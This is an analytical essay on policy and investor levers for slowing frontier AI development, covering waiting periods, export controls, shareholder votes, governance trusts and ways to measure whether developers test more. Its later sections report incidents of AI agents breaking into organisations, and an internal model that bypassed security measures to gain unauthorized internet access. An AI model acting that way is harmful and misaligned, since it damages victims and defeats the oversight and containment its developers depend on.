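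The form of the rule is better evidence of whom it would help. A wait that applies only to models well ahead of all existing ones mainly restrains the leaders and gives challengers 60 to 90 days to catch up. But if the rule uses a capability threshold that stays at the level of the best models of 2026, every ambitious newcomer will eventually reach it and have to pass the same tests as the leaders. If compliance costs $50 million a year, that is less than 0.1% of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue but half the revenue of a company with sales of $100 million. The government could pay for newcomers' first tests or raise the threshold as safety methods improve.

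According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, also objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could shut it down. He thinks that rules for companies with "armies of lawyers" will let those companies write the rules.

The first of these fears has some basis in recent events. In June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two of its best models from the public. Lawmakers from both parties asked what legal authority the administration had, and the Commerce Department lifted the controls by the end of the month. An agency with general power to block training runs could use that power to punish a company that had annoyed the president. The law could limit this by requiring the agency to publish its criteria, decide by a deadline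 and defend its decision in court. The law could also let a waiting period end automatically unless the agency gave written reasons to extend it.

### Foreign developers and export controls

A rule that binds only American developers creates the same leakage problem by giving foreign developers time to catch up. Amodei accepts this, writing that democratic countries can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian ones, "chiefly the Chinese Communist Party". In his November essay, he says American frontier companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

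This is an executive's estimate rather than a measurement, and Anthropic supports tighter export controls. Epoch AI's estimate that open models trail closed ones by about four months suggests a shorter lead. Many of the best open models are Chinese, but open models and Chinese models aren't the same group, so the figures don't directly conflict.

If American developers are nine months ahead of Chinese developers and each 75-day waiting period sets them back by 15 days, their lead would last for 18 generations of models. If each wait set them back the full 75 days, the lead would be gone in fewer than four. These figures assume that Chinese developers keep their own pace. They would probably slow down somewhat if there were fewer new American models to learn from, since one way to build a good model is to train it on a better model's answers (distillation). A law could also let an agency shorten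 the wait if the lead became dangerously small.

Export controls could lengthen the lead by limiting China's access to advanced chips, but American policy was far from settled in late 2026. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, Lau and colleagues report. Tencent was to get 150,000 of these and Alibaba 75,000, although the Pentagon now lists both as Chinese military companies. Nvidia and AMD had delivered none of the approved chips by then, and Nvidia says it has since stopped H200 shipments to China.

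Chinese developers can also use chips outside China, for example by renting restricted chips in overseas data centres. On November 16 the Commerce Department issued a rule against such rentals. A week later it restricted exports to seven companies in Southeast Asia, including Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company accused of helping China get restricted chips. Members of Congress want to go further in the defence bill. One proposal, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them. The House leaders of both parties support adding chip restrictions to the defence bill.

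The number of approved licences is therefore a poor measure of how much compute Chinese developers have. It leaves out smuggled and rented chips, and approved chips may never arrive. Better evidence would be the size of Chinese training runs and the time Chinese developers take to match each new American model. Even if that time grew, it would be hard to tell whether chip controls were the reason, because American developers have also tried to prevent distillation and theft.

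Chip controls also have drawbacks for a pacing policy. They encourage China to build its own chip industry, which would make later controls less effective. They may also make it harder to reach the global arrangement that Amodei wants as his third step, since China has less reason to accept limits from a country trying to keep it behind. One possible compromise is to relax some controls if China accepts inspection and a similar speed limit.

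A longer lead over China also wouldn't slow American developers by itself. They are usually within a few months of each other, so each would still have the same reason to hurry. Export controls give a legislature more room to impose a waiting period at home, but the legislature would still have to pass one.

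## What shareholders, boards and lenders can do

Investors can pressure a developer without waiting for Congress to act. Their options depend on whether the developer is raising private money, borrowing, or publicly traded.

| Tool | Who can use it | When it has most force |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse to fund | Private investors, buyers of new shares, lenders | Early rounds, when few others would pay |
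| Attach terms | Large private investors, lenders, suppliers that finance their customers | Before they hand over the money |
| Vote | Holders of voting shares | After listing, if no single group controls the vote |
| Elect directors | Voting shareholders and, at some developers, a trust or foundation | At any stage, if the company's charter allows it |
| Demand information | Private investors and lenders by contract, public shareholders by law | Before a funding round or a vote |
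| Sell | Anyone whose shares or loans have a buyer | Shortly before the company sells new shares |

### Refusing to fund

One investor's refusal can matter a lot to a young company. In 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX supplied about $500 million of the $580 million Anthropic raised in its second large funding round. Without FTX, Anthropic would have had to find another backer or grow more slowly.

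By the time it listed in November 2026, Anthropic had far more willing investors than it needed. The listing initially raised $81.3 billion, which rose to $93.5 billion when the banks running the sale used an option to buy extra shares. A $26 billion private sale to chip and cloud companies brought the total to $119.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company expects to keep about $117 billion after fees and payments to existing shareholders who sold.

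Investors ordered nearly seven times the shares on offer in Anthropic's IPO, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion to top SpaceX’s record debut*. About 85% of those orders would have had to disappear before the sale fell short. The orders overstate real demand, because investors often ask for more shares than they want when they expect to receive only some of them, but a boycott would still have needed a very large part of the market. The day before trading began, a group of scientists signed a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", but the shares still opened 34% above the offer price, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*.

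A developer can also raise large sums without going public. OpenAI raised $11 billion privately in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Nairametrics' *Anthropic IPO proceeds hit $93.5 billion as underwriters exercise extra share option* (2026).

### Attaching terms to the money

A private investor can ask for a board seat, regular information or a veto over some decisions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that, before the listing, investors who held one class of Anthropic's shares elected one of its seven directors. A lender can set conditions for paying out a loan and demand early repayment if the borrower breaks the loan's terms.

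The known conditions on Anthropic's financing mostly reward growth. The chip maker AMD, for example, agreed to buy up to $5 billion of shares as Anthropic received and installed its chips. Google had promised up to $20 billion more, subject to conditions. Both companies bought shares at the listing, and these purchases counted towards their earlier promises. Zinner calculates that this turned $12.5 billion of conditional financing into cash. Anthropic no longer has to meet any targets to get that money, which slightly reduces the pressure to grow. A safety condition would likewise stop working once the developer had been paid.

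A lender that wanted more safety could pay out a loan in stages and release each part only after independent testers had approved the developer's latest model. Holding back $10 billion would put pressure on a developer that needed the money. Changing the interest rate would have much less effect. Some ordinary business loans already have a lower rate if the borrower meets environmental targets, but the difference is usually under 0.1 percentage points. On the $42 billion of notes that Broadcom has arranged for Anthropic's chips, 0.1 points would be $42 million a year, or about 1% of the sales that Anthropic might lose from a six-week delay.

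Lenders also have limited reason to ask for more. In the early-release example, a lender owed $42 billion would expect to lose only $84 million from the added risk (0.002 × $42 billion), even assuming a catastrophe would wipe out the developer. The lender might charge that much extra, but the developer would pay it to gain $10 billion from early release.

Anthropic's lenders have even less influence since the listing. The share sale roughly doubled the company's cash, which already covered its commitments for the following year. A lender would have had more influence in early 2026, and may again around 2029 if Anthropic's sales don't keep up with its compute bills. Suppliers have other rights, such as remedies for unpaid rent, but Zinner points out that this doesn't show that a supplier has used them to apply pressure.

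### Voting at Anthropic

Anthropic has five classes of shares, which separate a claim on its profits from a say in its decisions.

| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders, other investors | Yes | Together, 49.9% of the general vote |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Google and Amazon | Yes | None on general matters |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
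| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the founders | No | Certain limited matters |

Each founder has one vote on how to use the single Class F share, according to Financial Express, so four of them can decide the general vote. Each founder also owns ordinary shares that carry another 1.6% of the vote, so together the founders control about 61% of the vote while owning only about 9% of the company. Amazon owns 14.6% and Google owns 13.4%, but neither has a general vote.

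If every other Class A shareholder wanted Anthropic to end a safety delay early, they would have less than 39% of the votes and would lose. They would also lose if they wanted the delay to last longer. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that the company would "not bend to either business or political pressure", Hindustan Times reports. The voting structure makes that promise easier to keep, but it also means that shareholders can't force him to keep it.

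The founders still have money at stake. Each owns shares worth about $20 billion at the offer price, so a 10% fall would cost each of them about $2 billion on paper. They have pledged 80% of their shares to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The pledge makes their personal loss smaller, but they may still want a higher share price so that more money goes to charity.

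Delaware law lets shareholders of a public benefit corporation sue if the directors fail to balance profit against the public interest, and the listing made this cheaper to do. Suing requires 2% of the shares in an unlisted company, which would cost about $30 billion at Anthropic's offer price, but only $2 million of shares in a listed one. A suit would probably succeed only in an extreme case, because courts accept almost any decision that directors made carefully and without a personal interest. People who would be harmed by an accident can't use this law unless they own shares.

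### Proposals at the large listed companies

Shareholders of American companies can also put a proposal to a vote at the annual meeting. Federal rules require them to have held at least $25,000 of voting shares for a year, or smaller amounts for longer ($2,000 is enough after three years). Someone who bought Anthropic shares at the listing can't qualify before November 2027, and Google and Amazon can't qualify through their Class N shares. Most proposals are only advisory, so a board can ignore one that passes.

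Several of the largest AI companies faced such proposals in 2024.

| Company and meeting | What the proposal asked for | Support | Controlling votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, December 2024 | A report on how it obtains training data | 36% | None |
| Alphabet (Google's parent), June 2024 | A report on AI and misinformation | About 18% | Two founders, about 51% |
| Meta, May 2024 | A report on AI and misinformation | About 17% | Mark Zuckerberg, about 61% |
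| Amazon, May 2024 | A board committee on AI | About 10% | None |

Controlling shares explain much of the low support at Alphabet and Meta. Without the founders' votes, support would have been more than a third at Alphabet and more than 40% at Meta. But controlling shares can't explain the result at Amazon, where ordinary shareholders rejected the proposal by about nine to one. Large fund managers were part of the reason. Vanguard, one of the biggest, supported none of the roughly 400 environmental and social proposals it considered at American companies in the 2024 season.

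These votes are weak evidence about what shareholders would do about catastrophic risk. None of the four proposals asked a company to delay a model or limit its capabilities. Shareholders may also vote against a proposal for a report because they think the proposal is badly drafted or expect to learn nothing new from the report.

Getting a proposal to a vote has also become harder. In November 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock market regulator, said it would stop ruling on most companies' requests to leave proposals off the ballot for the coming annual meeting season. Companies could decide for themselves, and a shareholder who disagreed would have to go to court.

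Shareholders can warn a company about a problem even when their proposal loses. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns about children's safety. The Straits Times reports that activist shareholders had raised the subject at Meta's annual meetings for years and that the company had resisted them.

### Electing directors

Electing directors gives shareholders more power than an advisory vote, because directors can dismiss the chief executive or stop a release. In 2021 Engine No. 1, a small investment fund, won three seats on the board of the oil company ExxonMobil while owning about 0.02% of its shares. It succeeded because the biggest fund managers, including Vanguard, voted for some of its candidates. A similar campaign could work at Microsoft or Amazon, which, like ExxonMobil, have no controlling shareholder, but not at Alphabet, Meta or Anthropic.

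#### Anthropic's trust

At Anthropic, the general vote elects only three of the seven directors, and the founders control that vote. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four. It has places for five trustees, who have no financial interest in the company and choose their own successors. Anthropic explains in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that its status as a public benefit corporation lets directors consider the public but doesn't make them answer to it, and that the trust is meant to add this accountability.

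The trust cannot dismiss Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes, but it could replace directors until a majority was willing to dismiss him. It could also choose directors who insist on longer testing. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board already has a two-member safety and risk committee, made up of the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official.

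Critics have long doubted that the trust could do anything the owners strongly opposed. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that shareholders could apparently overrule or abolish it, and that Anthropic had not published the details. The listing changed who can overrule the trust. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as giving that power to the founders and employees together. He also thinks the trust's members look like people chosen to run a company well rather than AI safety specialists. If he is right, the trust protects better against a takeover or a reckless chief executive acting alone than against a mistake that the founders and staff all support.

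The trust's independence will also depend on its directors' own finances. Reed Hastings, the lead independent director, personally holds only 9,410 shares, worth about $780,000 at the offer price. But a charitable fund he set up was interested in buying up to $300 million more, according to Financial Express. The best evidence that the trust matters would be a decision that the founders opposed and that cost shareholders a lot of money, but so far there has been no public sign of one.

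#### The board that dismissed Altman

In November 2023 the directors of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. They had the legal right to do so and had no fiduciary duty to investors. But more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

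OpenAI's directors gave almost no public explanation for firing Altman, which made it hard for anyone to take their side. They might have kept more support if they had published evidence of a dangerous model. But employees also had a financial reason to want Altman back, because they were about to sell some of their shares at a high valuation. Anthropic's trust could face similar opposition from employees, who also have a lot of money tied up in the company's shares.

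#### OpenAI's profit cap and its replacement

OpenAI once had another protection, a limit on what investors could earn. When it created a company to raise money in 2019, it capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they had put in. Someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit.

An investor who has reached the cap has a strong reason to prefer caution, because they gain nothing if the company doubles in value but could lose everything in a catastrophe. An investor below the cap gains from growth like any other shareholder. OpenAI's cap of 100 times the investment was so high that it would have affected decisions only after the company had become enormously valuable, which is when its models would probably be most dangerous.

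In October 2025 OpenAI replaced the capped returns with ordinary shares in a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, plus a right to more shares if the company's value rose more than tenfold over 15 years. Microsoft held about 27%. Investors now gain from every increase in the company's value, and the foundation, which was once supposed to get all profits above the cap, gets only part of them.

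The attorneys general of California and Delaware could influence this change because they oversee charities, and the nonprofit's assets had to keep serving its charitable purpose. They agreed not to oppose the plan on several conditions:

- The foundation appoints all of the company's directors and can remove them.
- On questions of safety and security, directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and not the financial interests of shareholders.
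- A safety committee of the foundation can require precautions, including stopping the release of a model. Its chair cannot be a director of the company.
- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about major changes to how it is governed.

On paper, OpenAI's duty to consider only the mission is stricter than Anthropic's duty to balance several interests. OpenAI's conditions also have an outside enforcer, which Anthropic's trust lacks because Anthropic was never a charity. But OpenAI's foundation and company started out with almost the same directors, so the directors were mostly overseeing themselves.

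The conditions could also change. Fortune (2026) quotes one observer who wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked to modify the agreement because its structure made it hard to list at a good price. Anthropic's experience suggests that investors don't demand much of a discount for public benefit status. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) predicted that this status might put some investors off, but Anthropic sold its shares above the advertised price range.

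### Demanding information

Private investors can negotiate for information that the public never sees. Listed companies have to publish quarterly accounts and disclose major events, but no general rule requires them to publish how long they tested a model or how much compute their safety teams received. Anthropic's prospectus therefore contains far more information about its debts than about its safety effort.

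A large shareholder or lender could ask every developer how many weeks it tested each model, how long it used the model internally before release, and what share of its compute went to safety research. Comparable figures would let investors see whether a developer cuts its testing when a rival gets close. Outsiders would still need to check the figures. WPXI reports that Anthropic recently let researchers from the nonprofit METR examine its internal data and interview its staff, and that METR estimated Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. Investors could ask other developers to allow similar access.

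Diversified investors have the best reason to ask. In the early-release example, $8 billion of the developer's $10 billion gain is business taken from a rival, so a pension fund that owns the same percentage of both companies benefits only from the other $2 billion. The fund also owns part of many other companies that a catastrophe would damage. If a tenth of the $20 billion of expected harm fell on companies in its portfolio, the early release would bring it no gain.

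### Selling, or staying to vote

An investor who dislikes what a developer does can sell their shares in it, but the buyer pays the investor, so the developer's cash doesn't change. After FTX went bankrupt, the people winding it up sold its Anthropic shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, none of which went to Anthropic. Selling can affect a company only by lowering its share price, which makes raising new money more expensive.

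Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen estimated the size of this effect in *The Impact of Impact Investing* (2021). When some investors refuse to hold a company's shares, the others have to hold more of them. Their portfolios become less balanced, so they want a higher return to make up for the extra risk. A simplified version of the model gives:

rise in required return = m × v × s × d/(1 − d) × (1 − ρ²)

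- m is the extra yearly return that investors expect from shares compared with safe assets.
- v is how variable the company's returns are compared with the market's. A company whose price swings are twice as large has a v of 4, because variance is the square of the swing.
- s is the company's share of the total value of the stock market.
- d is the share of investors' money that refuses to hold the company.
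- ρ (rho) is how closely the company's shares move with the rest of the market, where 1 means perfectly.

If investors with a fifth of all money boycott a company like Anthropic, its required return rises by about 0.04 percentage points (0.05 × 4 × 0.01 × 0.25 × 0.75, with m = 5%, v = 4, s = 1% and ρ = 0.5). On the $81.3 billion that Anthropic first raised, that costs about $30 million a year. If the boycotting investors held half of all money, the cost would be about $120 million a year.

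Berk and van Binsbergen apply their model to the American stock market, using the amount of money that actually followed ethical investment strategies. They estimate that these strategies raised the cost of capital by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. To raise it by one percentage point, ethical investors would need more than 80% of all investable wealth. They also studied companies that joined or left an index of socially responsible firms and found no detectable effect on the cost of capital.

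Other evidence points to a larger effect. In *The Price of Sin* (2009), Harrison Hong and Marcin Kacperczyk found that shares in tobacco, alcohol and gambling companies earned higher returns than similar shares, as would happen if many investors avoided them. But investors may also have demanded higher returns because of the risk of lawsuits, particularly against tobacco companies. A higher cost of capital may also reduce safety, because a developer short of money has more reason to release its next model early.

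In theory, voting can do much more than selling shares. In *Exit versus Voice* (2022), Eleonora Broccardo, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales find that if most investors care even a little about other people, voting leads to the best result for society, and selling generally doesn't.

For example, an investor with $15,000 of shares in a $1.5 trillion company would pay $30 towards the $3 billion of testing that would prevent $15 billion of expected harm. If that investor cast the deciding vote for the testing, everyone else together would be $12 billion better off. Even someone who valued a stranger's dollar at a thousandth of their own would gladly give up $30 for that. If the investor sold the shares instead, a less scrupulous buyer would take them and the testing wouldn't happen.

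Whether voting works better than selling depends on who has the votes. Broccardo, Hart and Zingales find that if most investors are purely selfish, selling works better, though neither usually achieves the best outcome. At Anthropic, the deciding majority consists of four founders, so an outside shareholder has little to gain from staying to vote, and not much from selling either. Keeping the shares makes more sense at Microsoft or Amazon, where ordinary shareholders have the votes. But even a successful proposal there would usually only advise the board, whereas shareholders in the paper's model make the decision themselves.

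### Reading the share price

Share prices might show whether investors punish a developer for slowing down. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that it was delaying the training of its next model, and its shares rose 15.9%. AI-linked shares had fallen after the calls for a slowdown in September. One day's price movement is very weak evidence that investors now reward caution.

Anthropic's shares had been moving a lot without any such announcement. The prices come from Ekonomist's *Dev halka arzın ardından gözler yapay zeka şirketinin hisselerinde* (2026), Zinner and WPXI.

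| Date | Price | Change |
|---|---|---|
| November 18 (offer price) | $83.00 | |
| November 19 | $97.17 | +17.1% |
| November 20 | $88.91 | −8.5% |
| November 27 | $91.88 | +3.3% in four trading days |
| November 30 | $106.45 | +15.9% |

The rise on November 30 added about $260 billion to the company's value, counting employees' options. That is far more than the delay itself could plausibly be worth, since the sales at stake were around $4 billion. Amodei's essay that day also asked for a federal law, and OpenAI published its own statement on safety standards. Investors may have expected regulation to protect Anthropic from competitors, or they may have been reacting to something else. In addition, the public had bought only about 6% of the company in the offering, and prices tend to jump more when few shares are available to trade.

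Economists use an event study to separate the effect of an announcement from everything else. They first use past prices to work out how a share normally moves with the market, and then subtract that normal movement from what happened on the day:

abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return)

Researchers estimate a and b from the share's earlier history, usually at least 100 trading days. Anthropic had traded for only six days before November 30, too few to estimate them reliably. The announcement should also be a surprise, with no other important news at the same time. This announcement was only partly a surprise, because Amodei had promised on the day of the listing to take as long as safety required.

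A convincing study would need many announcements. If Anthropic's shares typically move by 6% a day for reasons unrelated to the market, researchers would need about 36 similar events to distinguish an average effect of 2% from chance. They could learn more from each announcement by looking at prices in the minutes after it, and by including companies with a longer history, such as Alphabet and Microsoft.

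Rivals' share prices would also help explain a reaction. If investors think a delay will send Anthropic's customers elsewhere, Anthropic's shares should fall and Alphabet's should rise. If they expect a common rule that eases competition for every developer, both companies' shares might rise while chip makers' shares fall, because developers would need fewer chips. The September fall and the November rise could fit that second pattern, since many AI-linked companies sell chips or computing power, but two days of trading can't confirm it.

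## How to tell whether a lever is working

The absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence that a lever works. In the early-release example, an untested release adds 0.2 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, and a tested one adds 0.05. A hundred untested releases would have an 82% chance of causing no catastrophe (0.998^100), compared with 95% for a hundred tested ones. Judging a lever therefore requires checking whether it changes what developers do and, separately, whether that change makes a catastrophe less likely.

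### Setting up the check

Four decisions need to be on paper before the lever takes effect:

1. Which behaviour should change. "More caution" is too vague. "Weeks of independent testing before anyone uses a new model, inside the company or outside it" is something two people would measure in the same way.
2. What that behaviour looks like now. The record should start before anyone announces the lever, because a developer that sees it coming could cut its testing first and then take credit for restoring it.
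3. What to compare it with, such as developers or models that the lever doesn't cover.
4. What result would count as failure, and by what date.

Suppose a law rewards independent testing, and the three developers it covers go from an average of five weeks of testing to eight. Over the same period, two developers the law doesn't cover go from four weeks to six, because a serious incident has worried everyone. The law's effect is about one week, (8 − 5) − (6 − 4), rather than three. Economists call this method difference in differences. It assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the law.

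That assumption fails if the law affects the developers it doesn't cover. If they respond by cutting their testing from four weeks to three, hoping to overtake the others, the formula gives an effect of four weeks, and the law looks better because it led those developers to test less.

With so few developers, luck is also hard to rule out. There are ten ways to pick three developers out of five, so the three covered developers would make the three largest increases one time in ten even if the law did nothing. An investigator should therefore look at several releases, and at internal documents that explain why a developer changed its schedule.

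Suppose the legislature had decided that the law would count as a failure unless, within 18 months, covered developers increased their testing time by at least two weeks more than other developers did. A one-week difference would then count as a failure, and nobody could claim afterwards that one week was the aim. A second condition should cover what the testing achieved, such as how many serious faults the developer fixed before release. Otherwise a developer could pass by letting a finished model sit idle before releasing it.

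### What to measure

| Indicator | Who measures it now | What it can show | How to improve it without lowering risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of staff and compute on safety | The developer | What it gives up for safety | Rename existing teams |
| Time between training and release | The developer; outsiders see only the release date | Time available for tests | Delay the sale but use the model for research |
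| Models withheld | The developer | Willingness to lose sales | Withhold a model it couldn't serve anyway |
| Incidents reported | Developers, victims, journalists, outside researchers | Failures, and how openly the company handles them | Search less, or define "incident" narrowly |
| Speed of capability gains | Developers, METR, Epoch AI | Whether development has slowed | Leave out the best models |
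| Outside evaluators' access | Developers and evaluators | Whether anyone can check the other figures | Admit evaluators but keep key records from them |

#### Staff and compute

Anthropic has moved dozens of technical employees to safety and related work in recent months, and is moving more than 100 others. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), the first group came mainly from the teams working on pretraining (the first main stage of training), reinforcement learning (later training by trial and reward) and inference (running finished models). Diario TI reports that the second group includes leaders of capability work.

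Transfers are better evidence than new hires, because they take people away from making models more capable. Their significance depends on the size of the technical staff. If 150 people moved, that would be 15% of a staff of 1,000 but only 3% of a staff of 5,000. Head counts also matter less as AI does more of the research, since a developer can replace some of the people who moved with compute, so a good check would track both staff and compute.

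Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that Anthropic also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were and how many remain.

#### Release dates and withheld models

A long gap between training and release can mean that a company is testing a model carefully, or that it is using the model privately to build the next one. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three Anthropic models that finished training in July, in August or September, and in September or October 2026. All three were still unreleased in early November, and Anthropic's staff were using its most capable internal model in their own work. An investigator therefore needs to know when internal use began, when the model was released,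 and which tests came before each.

Withholding a model at least costs the developer sales. Anthropic held back its first Claude chatbot in 2022 to continue safety testing, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later. TIME's *Inside Anthropic, the AI Company* estimates the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Anthropic also held back a model called Mythos from February to June 2026. Amodei later said the company had probably given up much of a several-month lead by doing so, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by a software developer.

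Anthropic gave up less by withholding Mythos because it was short of compute. Withholding a model protects the public only if the developer can keep it secure. Tech Trenches says that an unauthorized group gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it.

#### Incidents

The number of reported incidents can rise because models have become more dangerous or because developers are looking harder. Recording who found each incident and how long it took to become public helps show which. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several incidents from 2026. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that its models had broken into three organizations. Hugging Face detected the intrusion by OpenAI's agents about a week before OpenAI announced it was responsible. Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May, but Google disclosed this only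 in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about it.

If a company learns of an incident four months after it happened, and only because a journalist asks about it, that is a worse sign than a high number of incidents. A company that mostly learns of its incidents from victims and reporters is probably missing others.

Two independent searches can give a rough idea of how many incidents both missed. Suppose a developer finds 20 incidents in its records and outside evaluators find 15, with ten on both lists. The evaluators caught half of the developer's 20, so their 15 may be about half of the total, which would then be 30. Together the two lists contain 25 incidents, leaving about five that nobody found. The estimate is too low if some incidents are hard for anyone to spot.

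#### METR's study of Anthropic's pace

METR's study of Anthropic is the most detailed measurement of a developer's speed. It ran from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and drew on test scores for unreleased models and interviews with about 15 staff. Mowshowitz quotes the results at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

METR estimated how fast Anthropic's AI capabilities are improving, using an Anthropic index that combines many capability tests into one score. Since October 2025, the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR judges that the pace has roughly doubled, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

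METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speed-up. It guesses that the use of AI in research accounts for about 80% of it, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If that's right, then without AI's extra help Anthropic would have improved its models only about 1.2 times as fast as before. The evidence for what caused the speed-up is weaker than the evidence for its size. In informal polls, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considered these answers very weak evidence because people gave them quickly and one person's gain doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount.

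The index also covers only well-specified tasks, which are easy to grade. Tech Trenches reports that its author avoided the newest Claude for most of the same year because it ignored instructions or invented files. His experience as a customer doesn't contradict METR's result, but it is a reason not to treat the index as a measure of everything a model can do.

The study provides a valuable but coarse baseline for judging levers. Anthropic's six-week delay is about 12% of a year, and losing that much time would lower the pace from 1.9 to about 1.7. The index could not detect that change because it is well within the margin of error, but it would probably detect the effect of a rule that halved the pace.

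Leaving out the newest unreleased models also gives a figure of 1.7. So a developer could appear to have slowed down as much as a six-week delay would slow it, just by excluding its best models from the calculation.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* uses public data that anyone can check, and finds strong evidence of acceleration since 2023 in three of four measures. It links the acceleration mainly to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. These measures can help show whether progress in released models has slowed across the industry, but not what a developer is doing in private.

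#### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, who examine a bank's own records instead of relying on what it publishes. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September to give such evaluators roughly the same access as an employee. METR's study was a separate project, according to a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), but it gives some idea of what access can achieve.

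METR compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with a private version and other internal data. It concluded that the public report understated how much development was speeding up, according to Chan and Huamani in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Readers of the public version alone could hardly have discovered this. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed the automated research part of an earlier Anthropic report and found that this part didn't adequately support its conclusion.

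The arrangement had serious limits. Anthropic could redact anything in METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still disclose how much access it had, that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. McCandlish argues that the details were commercially sensitive and could have shown other developers how to go faster. That is a reasonable objection to publishing them, but a regulator could read the full report in confidence, and Mowshowitz wants Congress to demand the full report.

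METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but companies give it access and free use of their models, according to METR's *Featured Research*. A developer that disliked its findings could stop inviting it. A law could require access and let an agency choose the evaluators. Until then, useful signs are how many requests a developer refuses, how long it takes to answer the others, and who makes the final decision on publication.

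### What developers did in 2026

| When | What changed | What outsiders can confirm |
|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate | The wording of the new policy |
| August | OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks | Little beyond OpenAI's account |
| September | OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models and halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra | That the model didn't come out |
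| October and November | Google released four Gemini 4 models | The release dates |
| November | Anthropic described a six-week training delay, a 14-day wait and staff transfers | That its October prospectus mentioned a delay |

Money, law, public pressure, an incident or the leaders' own convictions could explain changes like these. A company responding to an incident will usually fix the fault that caused it and then resume what it was doing. Public pressure tends to change what the public can see, and the change comes after the news coverage. If a law is responsible, the timing should match its deadlines, and the company may do no more than the law requires. A company that cares mainly about money will be cautious when that does little harm to its profits. Conviction is a more likely explanation when a company makes a large sacrifice that it could have avoided without outsiders noticing.

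No law seems to have required any of the pauses in the table.

#### Anthropic's abandoned pledge

In 2024 Anthropic was promising not to release models above certain capability levels until it had strong enough safety measures. TIME reported then that Amodei hoped the policy would push competitors to make similar promises. A rewritten policy took effect on February 24, 2026, and Semafor reported that under it Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

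Competition is therefore the most obvious explanation, but the motive behind it could have been either money or conviction. A company that wants sales would drop a promise that helps its rivals, and so would one that believes the world is safer with it in front. The two motives lead to different choices when the company is ahead. Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos while it led by several months fits conviction somewhat better, though the shortage of compute made that choice easier.

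#### OpenAI's pauses

Incidents best explain OpenAI's pauses. The August pause came roughly a month after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Lotz reports that the September delay followed an incident in which an internal model bypassed security measures and gained unauthorized internet access. Later that month, OpenAI halted GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns about safety, including unauthorized behaviour.

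Fear of lawsuits could also explain the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, since a customer harmed by a model with a known tendency to exceed its instructions would have a strong case. Knowing whether OpenAI kept using the model itself would help separate the motives. A company worried about losing control would restrict its own research use as well as sales, which fear of customers' lawsuits alone would not require.

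#### Google's releases

The head of Google DeepMind supported the call for a slowdown in September, but Google released its four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker. Google's own model had also carried out break-ins, so incidents do not always lead a developer to hold back. Google's case was less dramatic than OpenAI's, and the public learned of it later.

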